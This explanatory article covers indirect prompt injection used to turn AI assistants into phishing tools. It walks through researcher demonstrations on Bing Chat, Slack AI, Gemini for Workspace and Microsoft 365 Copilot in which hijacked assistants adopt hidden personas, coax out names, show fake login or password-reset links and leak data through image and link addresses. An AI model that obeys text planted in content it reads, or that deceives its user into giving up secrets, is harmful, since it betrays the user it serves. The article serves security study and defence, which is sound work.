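# Hijacked AI assistants that ask users for passwords, card numbers and clicks on phishing pages

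## How outside text can take over an assistant

An AI assistant is a product built on a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. It answers a user's questions and may read web pages, mail or files for them. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot are assistants. Some assistants also open pages, fill in forms or send mail, and these are usually called agents. Much of what an assistant reads comes from strangers, who can place instructions in the text that the assistant then follows instead of its user's. This is called indirect prompt injection. A hijacked assistant is the genuine product, with its usual name and window, following someone else's instructions while still appearing to serve the user.

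Attackers can use a hijacked assistant for phishing. The assistant asks the user for a password or card number, or presents a link to a fake login page as the next step in the user's task.

### One stream of text

Before a model writes a reply, the software around it assembles the text the reply should depend on, called the context. The context contains standing instructions from the company that runs the product, the user's conversation with the assistant so far, and any content the assistant has retrieved, such as a search result or an email thread. The model computes a likely next token (a word or a piece of one) from all of this text, adds it to the end, and repeats the process.

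OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published the message format for its gpt-oss models. Every message has one of five roles (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). Special marker tokens show where a message begins, where its label stops and where the message ends, and the software joins all the messages into a single string. A web page arrives as a tool message because the model got it by calling a browsing tool. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to give system messages the highest priority and tool output, including any command in a web page, the lowest.

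The model has learned this ranking, but no separate mechanism enforces it. David C compares this weakness to an older attack, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a website form, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this completely by passing the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, because it uses both only to predict the next token. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the system may do so.

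Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well a model's internal activations reflect the role labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier, a "role probe", to identify the label from the activations. Since only the labels differed, the probe could not learn from differences in the text. When they put text that sounded like a user under the tool label, the probe in three of the models they tested gave a probability of 79 to 88 percent that it was user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where this confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. The second result is a correlation, but together the two suggest why a model can mistake a request in an email for the user's own if it sounds like the user.

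David C doubts that developers will ever fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that an outsider can talk into using its privileges. Vendors can make an attack harder by training models to favour the right source or by marking retrieved text as data, but neither method guarantees protection.

### Where the instructions sit

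*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and classified the ways to deliver it. An attacker can put the injected text on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, perhaps after raising the page's search ranking. The attacker can also send the text directly, for example in an email that an assistant will process, or hide it in a passage that the user copies from a website and pastes into the chat.

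Hiding instructions in outside text takes little skill. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, mentions white text on a white background and non-printing characters. Attackers can place the instructions in a plain text file, a shared document or the data that a tool returns, and also in images or audio if the model accepts them. In general, the attacker needs to control some part of the model's input.

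The wording of injections has changed since 2023. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early injections could be plain commands, which models often followed without question, while the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering, which means manipulating people with a plausible story. The company's example, which outside researchers had reported in 2025, was an email that posed as a routine follow-up about a staff restructuring and mentioned in passing that the assistant had full authority to look up and submit an employee's details. In testing, the email worked half the time when the user made one particular request. Filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss such messages because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

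In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the assistant. When the attack comes through outside text, the attacker never talks to the assistant. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that the user is often the one harmed in these attacks.

### What phishing is after

Phishing predates language models by decades. A program called AOHell, released in 1994, let its users pose as staff of the internet provider AOL and ask people for their passwords by instant message. One of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry for *phishing* covers both requesting information outright and directing the victim to a fake website that requests it. That definition describes bogus emails. A hijacked assistant takes the email's place, but it is the real assistant, and the user has chosen to talk to it.

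The usual target is credentials, which in everyday use means anything that proves identity to a service, such as a password, a one-time code, or a session token (the string that keeps a browser logged in). NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms uses "credential" for the record that ties an identity to such proof, and "authentication secret" for the secret value. It divides these secrets by how long a thief can use them. A long-term secret, such as a password, works until someone resets it. A short-term secret, such as a one-time code, soon expires, so an attacker has to use it right away. Phishers also want information that isn't a credential in either sense, such as card numbers and names.

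An assistant can already see some of the information an attacker wants, but only the user can supply the rest. NIST lists the two cases as separate techniques. In the first, the injection makes the assistant leak material from resources it has access to, such as a mailbox. The software developer Simon Willison describes an example from January 2026 in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running log of such incidents. A user asked only for a summary of recent messages from the mail assistant Superhuman AI, but one of the messages carried an injection, and the assistant sent the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker.

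In the second case, the information is in the user's head or wallet, and the assistant has to get the user to hand it over. This is the case that matters for phishing. MITRE's *Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes an adversary instructing a model to seek sensitive information from its user, including credentials to privileged systems. The attack is weaker in one respect, since the user can refuse, but it can also obtain passwords that were never stored in a file, which a company can't protect by limiting the files its assistant may open.

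As products change, a hijacked assistant can get information that it once had to ask the user for. In a 2023 attack by Greshake and colleagues, injected instructions had the assistant coax a user's real name out of them in conversation. In July 2026 Willison reported an attack by Ayush Paul on Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Claude didn't need to ask for these details because it keeps memories of past conversations.

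### The steps of an attack

For a user to lose a secret in this way, five things have to happen in order.

1. The assistant reads content that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. The model obeys them.
3. The request for the secret, or the link, reaches the user's screen.
4. The user complies, by typing the secret into the chat or by entering it on the page behind the link.
5. The secret reaches the attacker.

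An attack can fail at any of these steps. Most of the attempts against ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of fail at the second step because the model refuses, though the company gives no count. At the third, the product may remove part of the reply before displaying it. Microsoft blocks certain untrusted links this way, whatever the model has written. The fourth step depends on whether the user does what the reply asks.

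OpenAI also uses a shorter description from conventional security work. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, typically following a link or sending data to an outsider. This describes automated theft well, but it leaves out the user, who in a phishing attack has to connect the source to the sink by giving up information or clicking a link.

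Figures about these attacks are easier to interpret when the steps are kept separate. If a model obeys an injection half the time in a test, at most half of exposed users would lose a password, and the true share could be far lower. A screenshot of an assistant asking for a password shows that the first three steps happened, but not the fourth, in which the user hands it over.

### Asking in the chat, or linking to a page

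The two forms of the attack differ at the fourth step. In the first, solicitation in conversation, the assistant asks for the secret and the user types it into the chat. In the second, the assistant presents a link to a phishing page, which imitates a trusted service to collect what the visitor enters. Greshake and colleagues described both in 2023, when they tested their attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat. An agent may not need to present a link, because it can open the fake page itself and then stop for a login handoff, the point at which it asks the user to sign in.

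When a user types a password into the chat, it enters the model's context and reaches the servers of the company that runs the assistant, but the attacker, who only wrote a paragraph on a web page, doesn't have it yet. Solicitation therefore needs exfiltration, a way to move data from the conversation to the attacker. A phishing page doesn't need exfiltration because its form sends whatever the user enters directly to the attacker's server, and the assistant plays no part after the user follows the link.

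The most common channel for exfiltration is a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an address carries data as well as a destination. The first part of the address names a server, and the rest can be almost any text. When a browser requests the address, the server receives all of it and commonly writes it to a log. If an injection gets the assistant to append the user's secret to an address on the attacker's server, the attacker can read the secret in the log once something requests that address.

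Clicking the link makes that request, but it can also happen without a click. If the address belongs to an image, the browser fetches the image as soon as it displays the reply, as Microsoft notes, and the request carries the secret. Messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack fetch a preview of any link in a message, and the security company PromptArmor warns that a user who talks to an agent through such an app can lose data as soon as the agent answers. An agent that can open pages or call other tools may make the request itself.

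Vendors have put a lot of work into closing this channel. OpenAI checks a link's address before the assistant shows it to the user or opens it. The address passes only if a web crawler with no access to anyone's conversations has already found that exact address in public. An address that contains a particular user's secret will almost never pass. If an address fails, the assistant has to try another source, or the user gets a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI considers a list of trusted sites too weak a safeguard because many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere.

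Gaps still turn up. Superhuman accepted images from a trusted Google domain that could also store submitted data. In May 2026 Willison noted that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak files through images in messages the agent sent to the user's own inbox. The attack on Claude exploited an exception to a rule about which addresses the assistant could fetch, and Anthropic has since removed the exception. These cases involved data the assistant could already see, but a secret a user types into the chat could leak in similar ways.

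Willison's general advice is to deny an attacker one of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, or a way to send data out. The first is hard to deny when a hijacked assistant asks for private data, because the user supplies it. Blocking ways to send data out is still effective, and a complete block would keep a password the user typed into the chat from reaching the attacker, but it would do little against phishing pages. OpenAI says that its check guards against quiet leaks through the web address, and that it does not guarantee that a site "won't try to socially engineer you".

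### How a link hides its address

Many assistants format their replies in Markdown, a simple text markup in which a few punctuation marks stand for headings, bold type and links. A Markdown link consists of the visible words in square brackets, followed by the real address in round ones. Here is an invented and harmless example:

`[Opening hours of the town library](https://example.com/growing-tomatoes)`

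The user sees only the words "Opening hours of the town library", underlined or in colour, but clicking them opens a page about tomatoes. The notation doesn't require the words to match the address, so they can even be the name of a bank or look like an address themselves. On a computer the user can usually see where the link goes by holding the pointer over it, but checking takes more effort on a phone.

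Markdown links can show a short label in place of a long address, which makes replies easier to read. An attacker can use the label to make a phishing page look like a routine sign-in link, or to hide an address with the user's own data attached to the end. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that the injected text can supply the complete link, so the model only has to pass it on. Markdown's notation for images is almost identical to the one for links, and a reply that contains an image can send data out before the user reads any of it.

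## The Bing Chat demonstrations of 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with an assistant, Bing Chat, that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Within about ten days the press had reported a case of outside text changing the assistant's behaviour. Someone had published a critical post about Bing Chat and then asked it to look them up. It found the post and was hostile to them from then on. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *More than you've asked for*, treat the incident as an accidental indirect prompt injection and ask what an attacker could do on purpose.

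The February version of their paper relies mostly on tests of mock assistants, with brief tests of ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The researchers got access to Bing Chat only after releasing that version. The May version, retitled *Not what you've signed up for*, adds tests of Bing Chat. These are much stronger evidence than the tests of mock assistants, though the earlier tests explain some of what happened later.

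### Mock assistants at temperature 0

The researchers built their first test assistants with LangChain, an open-source library that connects language models to tools. They used text-davinci-003, the largest base GPT model OpenAI offered at the time. Depending on the test, the assistant could search the web, view the page the user had open, fetch a web address, send mail or read an address book. Every tool returned material the researchers had prepared, and nothing reached a real website or mailbox.

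The researchers ran all these attacks at a sampling temperature of 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each next token. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input gives nearly the same reply each time and other people can repeat the test. But a success at this setting is weak evidence of how often an attack would work, because it shows only how the model responded to one exact text. A small change to the page or the user's question might have produced a different reply.

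In one test, researchers hid a 34-token instruction halfway through the Wikipedia article on Albert Einstein. When a user asked about Einstein, the assistant retrieved the article, and the hidden text made it search for a particular keyword. The search returned a second, longer set of instructions, which made the assistant talk like a pirate, a harmless way to make the takeover visible. The first instruction took up 1.8 percent of the 1,865 tokens in the context at that point, so an attacker may need to control only a small part of a page.

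A less successful injection directed the assistant to find out the user's real name and send it to the attacker through a search query. Greshake and colleagues found the models' social engineering unimpressive. Often the assistant never asked for the name, or it asked but failed to send the answer. LangChain contributed to the difficulty by keeping only the assistant's final answers in the conversation history, so the injected text dropped out of the context after one reply. The attack worked once the researchers made the assistant repeat the instruction in its answer, which kept the instruction in the history.

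The researchers later rebuilt the mock assistant on GPT-4 and added an order to avoid prompt injections to its standing instructions, but the attacks still worked. The assistant forwarded a malicious message to every contact in the address book, fetched new instructions from an outside address before each task, and saved an instruction to its memory that took effect again after a reset. These results are less alarming than they look because the software passed each retrieved email or page to the model as a system message, which gave the attacker's text the highest priority from the start.

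The February paper also did not establish whether extra training would stop the attacks. The researchers said text-davinci-003 had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and developers train it towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 this way, partly to make it harder to misuse, so trying the attacks on Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, tested whether such training would stop them.

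### A sidebar that could read the page

Microsoft had put Bing Chat in a sidebar of its Edge browser. In preview versions of Edge, users could let the assistant see the page open in the main window, for example to summarise a long article. Microsoft had not explained how the software chose what to read. In Vice's March 2023 article *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, Kai Greshake, the paper's first author, said that as far as the researchers could tell, the software inserted some content from the current tab when the sidebar conversation began.

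The user therefore didn't have to mention the page. By the time they had opened a website and the sidebar and typed a question on any subject, the attacker's text was already in the context.

The researchers set the injected text on the demonstration page in a font of size zero, so visitors saw an ordinary page while the sidebar still passed the text to the model. Greshake pointed out that an attacker need not control the whole site, since the injection could be placed in a comment on someone else's page. Most platforms don't let commenters choose a font size, though, so an injection in a comment would often be visible.

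For the paper's tests, the researchers opened web pages stored on their own computers because they did not want to plant injections on public pages that Bing's search engine could index and serve to strangers. They used the real assistant and interface, but the poisoned pages and the people chatting were their own. They also put one demonstration online for anyone to try. Willison linked to it in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* on 1 March 2023 and called it "a really clever attack".

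### The data pirate

In the online demonstration, which became known as the data pirate, hidden text told Bing Chat that the normal assistant was out of service and that an unrestricted bot with a pirate accent had taken over, with a secret goal of learning the user's real name. This is an injected persona, a character or hidden goal that injected text tells an assistant to adopt for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat adopted the persona at once. Vice reported that it opened with an "Arr", apologised for the confusion and said that "the regular Bing chat is offline due to some technical difficulties".

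The accent was included for the audience. The injected text printed in the paper omits it. Its instructions are to pose as Bing Chat, stay friendly and get the user's name without arousing suspicion.

In the sample conversation, one of the researchers plays the user and starts by asking about the weather. The assistant answers and later asks about the user's work, and the user says they are a journalist. The assistant is meant to collect the user's name, and once it has the name, it offers a personalised link that contains the name in its address. Its questions would all seem normal from a chatty assistant, and the user never sees a form or a warning.

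*Compromising LLMs* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) includes an example, from the researchers' talk at the Black Hat security conference, of a link that steals data when clicked. Its address starts with the attacker's server, continues with the user's name and ends with the address of a site about Paris landmarks. If the user clicks, the attacker's server receives the name and can send the browser on to the real site, so the user ends up on the page they expected.

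A name can matter as much as a password to someone who is reading anonymously. Greshake and colleagues had in mind a whistleblower, or a journalist working on a sensitive subject, whom a government wants to identify. The government could place the injection on pages that such people are likely to read and wait for them to visit.

MITRE later added the data pirate to its catalogue. PromptRiskDB's *Indirect Prompt Injection Threats*, a copy of that case record, labels it an "exercise" and lists the attack's steps, from building the page to harming the user. In the last step, the attacker "could" use the name for identity theft or fraud, but this did not happen in the demonstration.

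### Gift cards, account warnings and card numbers

The next set of tests targeted users' accounts. In the first, the injected text directed Bing Chat to convince the user that they had won a 200-dollar Amazon gift card. To claim it, the user had to verify their account by following a link and logging in with their Amazon credentials. The assistant kept its own name throughout and showed the link behind a harmless-looking label.

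In a second lure, Bing Chat was to warn the user that they would lose access to the service unless they urgently confirmed their Microsoft account through a link, and to assure them that the link was official. This seems more dangerous than the voucher lure. People have learned to distrust surprise prizes, and a search assistant is a strange source for an Amazon voucher. It is far less strange for a Microsoft product to ask about a Microsoft account, and a user who wanted to check the link might well ask the assistant, which had instructions to vouch for it.

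In another variant, the injected text had the assistant include the attacker's link in its answers wherever it fitted the subject, without any persuasion. In one screenshot, the reply lists two genuine search results and then the attacker's address as a third. The researchers present this as a way to spread malware, but the link could equally lead to a phishing page, and the user gets no unusual request that might put them on guard.

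The demonstration closest to ordinary card fraud is the least documented. Vice reported that the researchers had also shown Bing Chat asking for an email address and credit card details. In one example, the assistant told the user that it was about to place an order for them and needed their card information. Vice describes this in one sentence and does not print the conversation. The paper's appendix contains the injected texts for the name, the gift card and the Microsoft account, but none that asks for a card number. The attack plausibly worked, given that the others did, but outsiders can't check how the attacker worded the injection or how insistently the assistant asked.

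Other people soon built on the data pirate. *The Dark Side of LLMs*, a March 2023 essay by Greshake, describes a version by Roman Semenov in which Bing Chat got the user to open their bank's website and then guided them through a transaction. The attacker needs neither a phishing page nor a way to get data out, because the user is logged in to the bank's real site and carries out the harmful step on the assistant's advice. A link check would not flag the site because its address is genuine.

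### What the attacker wrote and what the model added

Greshake and colleagues' main conclusion from these tests was that the attacker only had to state a goal and the model would generate a way to reach it. The model produced the questions that moved the conversation from the weather to the user's job and then to a link, and it added urgency, authority and flattery, all without being instructed to.

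An assistant with an injected goal tailors its approach to whatever each user has just asked about, whereas the writer of a phishing email has to use one story for every recipient and can't respond if a reader hesitates. The attacker doesn't have to be present or even speak the language well.

The phrase "only a goal" describes some of the injected texts in the appendix better than others. The text for the Microsoft account specifies the urgency, the threat of suspension and the claim that the link is official, so the model only had to choose the wording. The text for the user's name gives detailed directions for disguising the link, with an example, but leaves the conversation to the model, which showed the most initiative there.

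These attacks took little skill. The researchers report that their injections often worked as intended on the first attempt, and they left the spelling and grammar mistakes of the first drafts in place to show this. In the GPT-3 tests a few months earlier, the assistant often failed to ask for the name. The researchers attribute the improvement to better models, which could follow complicated instructions and persuade people much more effectively. Bing Chat's model had safety training that text-davinci-003 lacked, but it still carried out the attacks better.

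Greshake and colleagues concede that the model sometimes told obvious falsehoods or pushed a user towards a link so bluntly that most people would balk. They expected more careful injections and newer models to do better, but did not test this.

### Why the chat filter missed the page

Greshake describes two of Microsoft's defences for Bing Chat, which he had to infer from the outside because the company kept its code private. Bing Chat's standing instructions were to refuse certain behaviour and end the conversation. A separate moderation layer checked what the user typed and what the assistant wrote back, and it appeared to react to well-known attack texts and certain keywords.

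That second layer didn't check web pages. Instructions that Bing Chat blocked when someone typed them into the chat box worked when they came from the open page. The designers seem to have been guarding against users who tried to make the assistant misbehave, and those users would type into the chat box. Users could still get the same instructions past the filter by disguising them.

The check on outgoing replies was of little use against this kind of attack, because a friendly question about someone's name or job contains nothing that a keyword filter would stop. The question is harmful only because of who wants the answer, and the reply doesn't show who that is.

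Greshake found that the persona, once in place, followed the user to other websites and tabs until the user reset the chat on a clean page. The whole conversation stays in the context, so text that entered at the start and the assistant's own replies in character still affect its answers ten questions later. In a related test, injected text made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and the researchers thought its own earlier answers might be helping to sustain the error.

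The security researcher Johann Rehberger used this persistence in a separate attack that spring, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*. The text on his page took over the assistant immediately but made it wait two turns of conversation before doing anything with the user's data. Such a delay makes the attack harder to trace, because by the time the assistant does something odd, the user may have moved on to another subject or site and has no reason to connect the behaviour with the original page.

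Greshake also came across an unplanned case. When he asked Bing Chat a question, it found the Vice article about the data pirate through an ordinary search and began to imitate the attack described there. Greshake notes that the article contains no injection, and he does not explain the behavior. But the article quotes part of the data pirate's hidden text, and the model may have treated the quotation as an instruction.

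### Screenshots instead of success rates

The researchers report only qualitative results for Bing Chat. They give no figure for how often an injection worked, or how often the assistant then asked for the name or showed the link. Their evidence is a set of conversations they chose to print.

Greshake and colleagues say they did not count how often the attacks worked because a conversation develops differently depending on what the user first asks. A fair count would need many opening questions, many wordings of the injection and repeated runs of each. It would also have to follow the assistant over several turns to see whether its story stayed consistent. Microsoft also kept changing Bing Chat, and the researchers could not control its temperature or any other setting, though they could in their mock assistants. They warn that exact reproduction is hard to guarantee.

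A handful of conversations is enough to show that the attack was possible. A widely available assistant followed a stranger's instructions in the text of a page and showed the user a request or a link. Rehberger's test also showed that data could reach an attacker's server, because he printed what his own server received. The tests don't show whether an unsuspecting person would be deceived, because researchers played the victim and knew what information the assistant had been told to get, and no member of the public lost anything.

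The paper also calls for a user study but does not include one. Its evidence on how people respond comes only from related work, such as a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues in which ChatGPT's moral advice swayed people who knew it came from a chatbot. Taking advice on a moral dilemma is different from giving up a password, and only later experiments measured how much people will disclose to an assistant that is trying to extract information from them.

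Bing Chat was also the only real product on which the researchers tried these lures. Their tests on GitHub Copilot concerned the code it suggests. They had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant that reads a company's mail and files, but they expected the same attacks to work on both.

### Microsoft's response

Greshake and colleagues say they informed OpenAI, Microsoft and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security once they realised that their attacks worked on Bing Chat as predicted. Microsoft told Vice that it was aware of the report and was "taking appropriate action to help protect customers". It added that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge and advised people to be careful about giving out personal information.

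The remark about the preview version was fair for the sidebar, since few people used those builds, but it didn't apply to the weakness as a whole. According to Greshake, people could also bring an injection into a chat by pasting in a document without noticing what it contained, and the episode with the Vice article suggests that search results could influence Bing Chat too. Following the advice to be careful would mean distrusting the assistant that Microsoft was encouraging users to rely on.

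Microsoft's first visible step was to stop Bing Chat from reading any page on the web host where the data pirate was, but the block covered only that host. In March, Greshake offered a different injected page that lifted Bing Chat's restrictions, and reported that it worked for anyone who saved a copy and opened it from their own computer.

Much the same happened to Cristiano Giardina, an entrepreneur who launched a website at the end of April that brought back "Sydney", the moody personality Bing Chat had shown in its first weeks. Giardina hid a 160-word injection in a corner of the page, and the site drew more than 1,000 visitors in a day. They had come to talk to Sydney, so nobody was deceived. The injection stopped working in mid-May, then worked again for a while after Giardina moved it to another host. Caitlin Roulston, a director of communications at Microsoft, said the company was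 blocking suspicious websites and improving the filters that text passes through before it reaches the model. Sahar Abdelnabi, who co-wrote the paper, said of such fixes in general that stopping one website or one kind of prompt is possible but does not solve the problem.

Greshake and colleagues doubted that filtering the web pages could work reliably. A second model that inspects each page for hidden instructions may miss an injection that the assistant understands if it is weaker than the assistant, and can be hijacked by the injection itself if it is just as capable. They were a little more hopeful about a supervisor that never reads the page and looks only for signs of an attack. It might catch some scams, they thought, because an offer of a gift card looks suspicious whatever page the assistant has been reading. They expected it to do worse against false summaries, which it can't recognise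 without reading the source.

The best-documented repair addressed Rehberger's attack, in which a hijacked Bing Chat could leak data by displaying an image whose address contained it. He reported the attack to Microsoft on 8 April, and on 15 June the company told him that a fix was in place. In tests described on Embrace The Red, Bing Chat then loaded images only from a few of Microsoft's own addresses, and the old attack failed. Rehberger notes that Microsoft may also have made changes he couldn't see. The image restriction would have stopped a name or password from leaking as soon as a reply appeared, but it would not have stopped the data pirate's personalised link or the gift card page, which required the user to click.

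## Workplace copilots and custom chatbots, late 2023 to 2024

In most of the Bing Chat demonstrations, the user had to open the attacker's page. Workplace assistants made this unnecessary because they search a user's mail, messages and files for text related to a question, and other people can add text to all of these. An attacker could send an injection to a chosen person and wait for the assistant to find it.

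A December 2023 case involved Writer, a tool for drafting documents that let users add web pages as sources in a chat. *Data Exfiltration Using Indirect Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2023) quotes researchers who prepared a page that took over the chat once a user added it. They could then steal uploaded documents, the chat history, and private information that the model persuaded the user to reveal. This attack required the user to choose the page, but in three demonstrations from 2024, the user only had to ask the assistant about something at work.

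### Slack AI and the invitation to sign in again

Slack is a workplace messaging service that organizes conversations into channels, some private and some open to everyone in the company's workspace. Slack AI answers questions about these messages, and it searches public channels even if the user has never joined them. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack that relies on this. The attacker, who needed an account in the workspace, created a public channel with no other members and posted instructions for Slack AI there. Colleagues would find the channel only if they searched for it.

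In the phishing version, the user asked Slack AI to summarise the day's messages from one person, such as their manager. The attacker had planted a message that mentioned that person. Slack AI answered with a link to the attacker's site, presented as a way to reauthenticate. The pretext is believable because workplace software often asks people to sign in again.

PromptArmor used the same invitation to steal an API key, a secret that one program uses to identify itself to another. A user had saved the key in a private channel that nobody else could read. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, it retrieved both the user's note and the attacker's message. It then showed what looked like a loading error, with a link to reauthenticate. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it gave the key away, even if the user then saw no familiar login form and closed the tab.

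Slack AI cites the messages behind its answers, but a suspicious user could not always trace an attack from those citations. In the phishing version, the citation led to the attacker's channel. When Slack AI leaked the key, it cited only the user's own private channel, and the attacker's message didn't appear on the first page of search results. PromptArmor thought chance played a large part in what Slack AI cited.

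PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August 2024. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that letting members search public channels they hadn't joined was "intended behavior". Slack was defending members' access to public messages, but PromptArmor had complained that Slack AI followed instructions in them. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. The timing suggests that publication prompted the patch, though Slack has not confirmed this.

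In a short statement the next day, Slack (2024) said that an attacker with an account in the same workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances". The company had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not explain what the patch changed.

SC Media called the problem insider phishing, which accurately describes the attack PromptArmor tested. But on the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also began reading uploaded files and documents from connected Google Drive accounts. PromptArmor thought an outsider could probably now succeed if an employee downloaded a PDF containing hidden instructions and then uploaded it to Slack. PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change and did not try this.

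### Gemini and the false password alert

Anyone who could email the victim could plant instructions for Google's assistant, Gemini for Workspace, without an account in the victim's company. The assistant appears in a sidebar in Gmail and Google's other office products, where it can summarise and search messages. Martin and Yeung (2024) tested it for the security company HiddenLayer in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*. They wrote their instructions in white and emailed them to their own inbox.

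The first injection was a joke that made Gemini greet the user as an admiral and recite a poem. The next one took effect if the user asked about their itinerary for a trip to Cancún, or about the email itself. It instructed Gemini to warn the user that someone had compromised their password, and to send them to a web address to change it immediately. The address imitated Google's, with zeros in place of two letters. The hidden text also instructed Gemini not to reveal the email's contents, and to make sure the user had changed the password before continuing.

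That last instruction would have made the fake reset a condition of getting any help with the trip. Martin and Yeung show only one reply, so it's unclear whether Gemini would have kept insisting if the user had objected. They also don't describe a page at the address, so their test covers the on-screen request but not the collection of a password.

A careful reader might have noticed the zeros, which a Markdown link would have hidden behind a label. But the warning about a Google password came from Google's own assistant inside Gmail, where people might expect such a warning. The Microsoft account lure in Bing Chat likewise benefited from appearing in Microsoft's own assistant.

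Martin and Yeung found other ways to get instructions to Gemini, which they tested with harmless song lyrics. Gemini in Google Slides summarised a presentation automatically, so instructions in the speaker notes took effect before the user had asked anything. In Google Drive, a file shared from a different account could change Gemini's summary of another document once the researchers had renamed the shared file to match the subject of the user's question.

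Google closed the report about the email as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and gave a similar answer about Slides. Researchers and vendors still disagree about whether such reports describe vulnerabilities. Google later published defences against this kind of attack, but in July 2025 Tom's Hardware quoted 0din researchers who said hidden text in an email could still make Gemini show a false security alert. By April 2026 Google was no longer promising a complete fix. Writing for the company in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) said that this is not a technical problem you solve and move on from.

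### Copilot and the fake admin page

Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect who co-founded the security company Zenity, presented several attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. One of the best-known used Copilot to write phishing emails in a victim's style and send them to the victim's colleagues. Several of the demonstrations, including this one, required the attacker to take over the victim's account first, according to *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (Lazzaro, 2024).

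Another demonstration made Copilot phish its own user without a stolen account. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) credits it to Gal Malka. According to Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024), an outsider could plant the text for this attack with one email, Teams message or calendar invitation, and the victim didn't have to open it. Copilot read Teams messages from outsiders even if the user had not accepted them.

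The slides for *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, 2024) include the injected text. It was written for a user who asks how to reach the Power Platform admin center, a Microsoft website where administrators manage their company's business applications. The text opened with an ordinary description of the admin center, which made it a good match for the question. It then instructed Copilot to search the web for the attacker's site and reply with only a short line naming the admin center, followed by a numbered reference that led to the attacker's site. In TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024), a reporter who saw a preview described a fake Microsoft login page that would collect the victim's credentials.

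This lure is more convincing than the ones in Slack and Gmail because Copilot appeared to give exactly what the user had asked for, while those assistants interrupted the user's task with an error or an alarm. The user wanted to reach a site that requires a login, so a login page would not surprise them. Anyone who asks this question also probably has an administrator's account, which is more useful to an attacker than most accounts.

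Companies add references to their assistants so that users can check the answers, but this attack put a malicious link in the reference. Microsoft had restricted the web addresses and images that Copilot could display, yet a reference could still show a link. Bargury showed that a planted message can also influence which references appear. In a related attack on payment details, Copilot gave the attacker's bank account number while still citing a genuine file.

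The attacker had to guess roughly what the victim would ask Copilot, although Microsoft's suggested prompts, such as one for summarising email, made some questions easy to predict. The phishing version also needed Copilot's web search, which Zenity Labs' *Indirect Prompt Injection* describes as off by default, so a company that had left it off would probably have escaped this version. Even with web search on, Copilot could return a link only if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, listed the site.

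Bargury had told Microsoft about the attacks privately, and Zenity called the cooperation very positive. In Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024), Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, compares "post-compromise abuse of AI" to other things intruders do after breaking in. That comparison fits the attacks that begin with a stolen account, but not the phishing demonstration, which begins with an email from a stranger.

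Zenity counted ten security mechanisms in Copilot, and none of them stopped the attack. When Zenity Labs published its account in August, it was still working with Microsoft on defences and had no fix to report. If Microsoft blocked the wording used in the attack, Zenity expected to find another that worked within a few minutes on average and a few hours at most. According to TechTarget, Bargury advised companies to monitor their conversations with Copilot and look out for injections. But he told Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, that Microsoft's existing tools might detect someone making repeated attempts but would not detect a single message written for a particular victim.

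Zenity's first piece of advice to developers was to stop displaying links and images in an assistant's answers. That would have removed all the clickable links in these attacks, though an assistant could still write out an address for the user to type. It would also have made answers harder to check, and Zenity acknowledged that its advice would make products less useful.

None of the three reports gives a success rate, and in each the researchers asked the questions themselves. Lazzaro points out that Bargury's demonstrations were proofs of concept and not evidence that criminals were using Copilot this way. The reports do show that the method no longer depended on one search chatbot, since it worked on products from three companies. Slack patched an attack that required an account in the victim's workspace, while Google declined to treat its case as a security issue, although that attack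 was easier to deliver because it required only the victim's email address.

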